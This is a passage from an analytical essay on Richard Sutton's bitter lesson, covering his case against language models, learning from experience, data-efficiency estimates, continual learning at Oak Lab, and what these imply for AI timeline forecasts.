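Existing comparisons can't settle the matter because developers rarely disclose how they train their models. A model that uses no tools during a test may have trained on problems that a symbolic program generated, with an interpreter or proof checker checking its answers. Marcus suspects that most modern models have trained on the output of symbolic rules. A proper test would have to control for both training and tool use.

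Researchers could train three versions of a model, each at compute levels spanning several orders of magnitude. The tool-free version would have no code execution or proof checking, in training or in use, and no data from symbolic generators. The general-tools version would have all three. The hand-built version would add to these components people designed for the domain, such as a routine that picks out the objects in a grid.

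The researchers would then test all of them on puzzles and theorems that people wrote after training ended, in unfamiliar formats. *PotARCin* (2026) suggests also checking whether a solver can reuse the rule it inferred from a puzzle on closely related ones. A model that had only found a shortcut to the first answer should do worse on the variants.

If the tool-free models caught up as compute grew, learning would have replaced the symbolic machinery, and Marcus's claim that networks need it would be false. If they levelled off at a higher error than the models with general tools, Marcus would be right. Sutton could accept that result too, because an interpreter is as general as the search he recommends. The results would count against the bitter lesson only if the hand-built models kept or widened their lead at the largest compute budgets, across many domains.

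## Sutton's case against language models, 2025 and 2026

People often cite large language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success, because a simple learning method and a huge amount of compute produced abilities that decades of handwritten grammar rules never did. Sutton only partly agrees, because he thinks language models also depend on human knowledge. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

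Sutton's answers in the interview were more guarded than Patel's headline, which said that Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. He called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he told an audience at MIT that they are both an example and a counterexample, and that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach supersedes them.

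### From imitation to experience

Sutton gave most of his reasons in the interview and in a paper with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. The argument has four steps:

1. Pre-training teaches a language model to imitate text that people have written.
2. That text contains a finite amount of human knowledge, and developers are running out of the useful part.
3. Imitation gives a model no goal in the world and no way to find out whether what it did worked.
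4. A system that tries things and learns from the results keeps producing new data as it improves, so it should eventually overtake the imitators.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote that developers had used up, or would soon use up, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, but they didn't estimate how much was left. They also argued that a system that imitates people also learns their errors. A system trained on the thought of 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newton's terms, and it would need experiments to get any further.

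The third step depends on where a system gets its feedback. Silver and Sutton give the example of an assistant that suggests cake recipes. An expert could read each recipe and rate it, or someone could eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call the eater's report a "grounded" reward because it measures the recipe's effect in the world. If the assistant learns only from expert ratings, it can't discover that a recipe the experts dislike makes a better cake.

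Many results take years to arrive. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent, in which a system keeps estimating how well things will turn out and learns from changes in the estimate. In simplified form,

signal for a step = reward received now + new estimate − old estimate

If a chess program estimates a 50% chance of winning and capturing a bishop raises the estimate to 60%, the program treats the 0.1 increase as an immediate reward for the capture. Sutton told Patel that someone building a company over ten years learns from signs of progress in the same way. But a chess program gets accurate estimates by playing millions of games to the end, which nobody can do with companies that take ten years to build.

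Sutton applies the same reasoning to science. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that when a generative model's output is good, the reason is usually the material it learned from, and that the model can't evaluate what is truly new. This is a fair criticism of imitation alone, but a model that runs its own code or submits its proofs to a checker can reject its bad ideas, and by 2026 the leading developers trained their models that way.

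The best support for the fourth step is AlphaGo Zero's success without training on human games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such systems never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems, and that the field turned to human data because that data covered a much wider range of tasks.

### Is text built-in knowledge?

Sutton treats text as human knowledge that developers put into a system. In his 2019 essay, he used the idea of human knowledge more narrowly, for theories of chess or vision that researchers designed into programs. He counted deep learning in vision as a win for general methods, although AlexNet learned from hand-labelled photographs. AlexNet would also be a mixed case if the use of human data makes language models one.

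Sutton has in effect moved towards the position of Brooks, who in 2019 counted labelled examples as built-in knowledge. But Brooks thought human effort would always be needed somewhere, while Sutton wants to remove it.

Handmade features and human text limit a system in different ways. A chess program can't revise a bad rule that its designers fixed in place, whereas later training can change any weight in a language model. The model could still plateau if the text ran out or if it never learned anything that the people who wrote the text didn't know. But adding another source of data might solve that without discarding the model.

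### Human data as a starting point

Patel made this suggestion in the interview. He thought pre-training gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, and that developers can then train it by trial and error. He agreed that most compute would eventually go into learning from experience, but saw no reason such learning couldn't start from a language model.

Trial and error works only if a system sometimes succeeds. A network that chooses every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 10^47 chance of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never earn a reward. If pre-training raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, and training can then make such answers more likely.

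Silver and Sutton's own examples fit this account. AlphaProof saw about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more from experience. They also cite DeepSeek, which rewarded a model for correct answers without teaching it how to reach them, but had already pre-trained it on human text. The Ring-Zero models also began with pre-training on human text.

Sutton replied that people could have started with human knowledge in every case of the bitter lesson, and that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He suggested that people get psychologically locked into the approach, though he said he was speculating. AlphaGo is a difficult case for his view, because DeepMind started with human games and still dropped them a year later. Competing companies have a strong incentive to drop pre-training too if it starts to hold them back.

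By 2026 Sutton sounded more relaxed about this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with investors, he said there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge". Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of his new company, said developers could do as much pre-training as they wanted, provided the model kept learning afterwards.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended pre-training as a rough substitute for evolution. Evolution has already shaped an animal's brain and body by the time it is born, which is why a foal can stand soon after birth. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a network a head start by having it imitate text.

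Sutton considers imitation a poor model of how minds develop. He argued that nobody shows a baby which muscles to twitch, and that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for any individual to work out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial and error.

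Sutton may be right about animals but wrong about the order in which machines acquire abilities. Forecasts of transformative AI are mostly about work such as programming and research, much of which people learn from each other. A machine could do much of this work before anyone builds one that matches a squirrel's abilities.

### A million times as many words

In June 2026, Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about 50,000 to a million times as much text, depending on the model.

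Patel estimates that including everything people see and hear would raise the human figure to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and lower the ratio to around a thousand. He doubts that this extra data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf receive much less of it and have the same general intelligence.

He also answers the comparison with evolution. The human genome holds at most about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a pre-trained network in it. He thinks it more likely that evolution found a good learning procedure. This doesn't quite refute Karpathy, because a good learning procedure is also a head start, and pre-training could be an inefficient way to make up for the lack of one. But that doesn't explain why, even after pre-training, models need so much more data than an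 educated person does to learn each additional skill, such as another programming language.

Larger networks learn more from each example, so one might hope to close the gap by adding weights. The Chinchilla study's formula can be used to check this:

loss = floor + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and a and b are constants. When developers divide compute efficiently between weights and data, the weights term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the weights term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returned to its old value. The network would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel gives a factor of about ten. The exponents from the later replication attempt, about 0.35 and 0.37, give about seven.

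Even the lower ratio of a thousand far exceeds this limit. If the formula holds, people learn along a different curve from transformers, and making transformers larger won't move them onto the human curve.

Patel also cites the market for expert work. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. The companies' job advertisements show that developers want this material, but not how much of the models' progress comes from it.

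He also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, and infers from it that data drives progress. Trailing developers can copy a leading model's answers through its public service but can't copy its training methods. But those answers also reflect whatever methods produced the leading model, so quick copying is weak evidence about why that model was ahead.

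Models could still automate office work even if they depend on experts to teach them. If a company paid 200 experts $100,000 each for every skill, teaching a model 1,000 skills would cost $20 billion, which is enormous but not absurd if customers then use the model billions of times. Patel similarly argues that developers can afford to be very inefficient because they spread the cost over so many uses. Jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day are harder to automate this way, and Patel counts software engineering among them. The cost of expert teaching also rises with the number of skills, and cheaper chips do little to reduce it.

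Learning from experience doesn't necessarily take less data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that the models in Waymo's self-driving cars learn from real and simulated experience. The cars have travelled more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, while the article's author qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours. AlphaGo Zero needed far more games than any person could play in a lifetime. Sutton's alternative therefore has to learn much more efficiently, as well as from a different source.

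### Learning after release

Sutton objects more specifically that a language model's weights stop changing when people start using it. He thinks an agent must keep learning because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind, if only because it contains many other minds. In his view, no training set can cover the habits of a particular client or the quirks of a particular office, so an agent has to learn them on the job.

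They reject synthetic data, meaning examples that a program generates, for the same reason. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Experts would have to work out what the drone needs to learn before they could write the program. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers have to correct the simulator whenever it differs from the road, and that an agent could do this itself if it learned its own model of the world.

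Language models adjust to new information in their input. Sutton doesn't count this as learning because the weights stay the same, but a user mostly cares whether the system gets better at the job. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the model inside it stays fixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this, but the benchmark's games are short and Astra's scores depended heavily on its memory settings, so it's unclear how well the approach would work over a year in a job.

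Simply updating the weights after every conversation causes another problem, catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new damages what the network already knew. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its code-completion model in large batches. Javed counts this as continual learning but notes that it can't teach one person's copy of the model something specific.

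Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to look for a better method. They want to give every weight its own learning rate, which the network also has to learn, so that a new example changes only the weights it should. They also want to keep adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety a network starts with. Javed thinks developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the learning rates have to develop along with everything else.

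The company takes its name from Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". At MIT he illustrated it with a video of a baby playing with toys. A simplified version of the process is:

1. The agent notices a feature of its experience, such as a rattling sound.
2. It sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option, a way of behaving that solves the problem, such as shaking the toy.
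4. It learns what tends to follow when it uses the option, and plans with this knowledge.

An agent that combines options into larger ones might eventually plan a journey without planning each muscle movement. But Sutton admitted in the lecture that he couldn't show large-scale examples, mainly because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet. OaK therefore has no scaling curve to compare with a transformer's.

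Some of Sutton's colleagues have wondered whether OaK follows his own advice. After an earlier lecture, Jake Beck told the TalkRL podcast that he found it odd for Sutton to warn against building in structure and then propose so much of it. Sutton could reasonably reply that the structure concerns learning in general and contains nothing about any domain, but that defence works equally well for a transformer.

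Sutton also seems to have become more critical of existing methods. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a strong enough foundation for the era of experience. By the time he founded Oak Lab, he was calling deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The later statement suggests that developers will have to replace much of the foundation of their present systems, which the earlier one suggested they could extend.

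Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current memory chips. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubled every 18 months, it would improve a hundredfold in ten years, enough to cut the power needed from 2,000 watts to 20. If it doubled only every 2.5 years, it would improve 16-fold over the same period, and the agent would still need 125 watts. Both calculations assume that somebody has found the algorithms.

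### Sutskever, LeCun and Altman

Critics of scaling often group Sutton's remarks with those of other prominent researchers, whose words support more modest conclusions. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now back to research, "just with big computers". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for training compute, a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years. Sutskever therefore expected limited gains from that growth, but he didn't say that compute had stopped mattering.

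Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Because of the word "just", someone who expects language models to need a new training method could agree. LeCun goes further and proposes a network that would predict a compressed description of what will happen, leaving out unimportant details such as individual pixels, and would learn much of this by watching. A connected system would learn by acting.

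Sutton also wants abstract predictions. In a July 2026 talk reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), he criticised the industry for treating world models as low-level physics simulators, when they should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make someone happy. He and LeCun agree that language models aren't enough, but Sutton puts action and reward at the centre of his alternative, while LeCun gives a larger role to observation.

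OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2026 that there was another architecture to find, with "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus quotes this in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* as an admission that scaling won't lead to general intelligence. Altman's words don't imply that. He bet that a better architecture exists and said he would look for it with AI's help, but he could still think that transformers would reach general intelligence more slowly.

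None of these statements includes a measurement showing that scaling is ending. Transformer found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon, and described the doubts as mostly a hunch. Sutskever and LeCun also run companies that depend on finding something better. Investors have put more than a billion dollars into LeCun's company, and Silver has reportedly raised about as much for his, so investors evidently think the bet is worth making.

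### Which curve to extrapolate

If Sutton is right, forecasters could be correct to believe the bitter lesson and still be extrapolating from a method that will soon be surpassed. The scaling laws and measurements of algorithmic progress they use describe transformers learning from text, and Epoch AI's estimate of the training requirement assumes that a model learns by imitating human writing. A new method could use the same chips, but forecasters would need a new scaling law and a new estimate of the training requirement.

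A change of method can bring the date forward. Someone extrapolating from LSTMs in 2016 would have missed the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate needed about 352 times less compute at the scale of a large 2023 training run. If Altman's predicted architecture brought a gain of that size on top of the usual progress, the date would come about two and a half years sooner at the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year. The date would not change if the usual progress already depends on occasional discoveries of this size.

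If language models level off too early, the date depends instead on when someone gets continual learning to work. Large computers would be ready by then, but real experience takes time to collect. An agent that learns from a customer's reply has to wait for the reply, however fast its chips are.

Developers could shorten the wait by running many copies. A million agents that each saw ten results a day would collect about 3.7 billion results a year, over thirty times the number of proofs AlphaProof generated. Sutton has discussed sending out copies that learn different things and report back, though he warned that knowledge taken in this way could corrupt a mind. For such a system, a forecaster would need to track training compute as well as the number of agents in use, how long they wait for feedback and how well they can share what they learn.

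Sutton doesn't appear to base his own forecasts on any compute curve. After winning the Turing Award, he gave IBM a 25% chance of human-level AI within five years and a 50% chance within fifteen, almost the same forecast as in his slides from about 2015. In July 2026, according to *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026), he put the chance of understanding intelligence at a deep level at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. That milestone is somewhat different, but his median has stayed at about 2040 since before the first GPT, as one might expect from someone who thinks progress in language models is weak evidence about the date.
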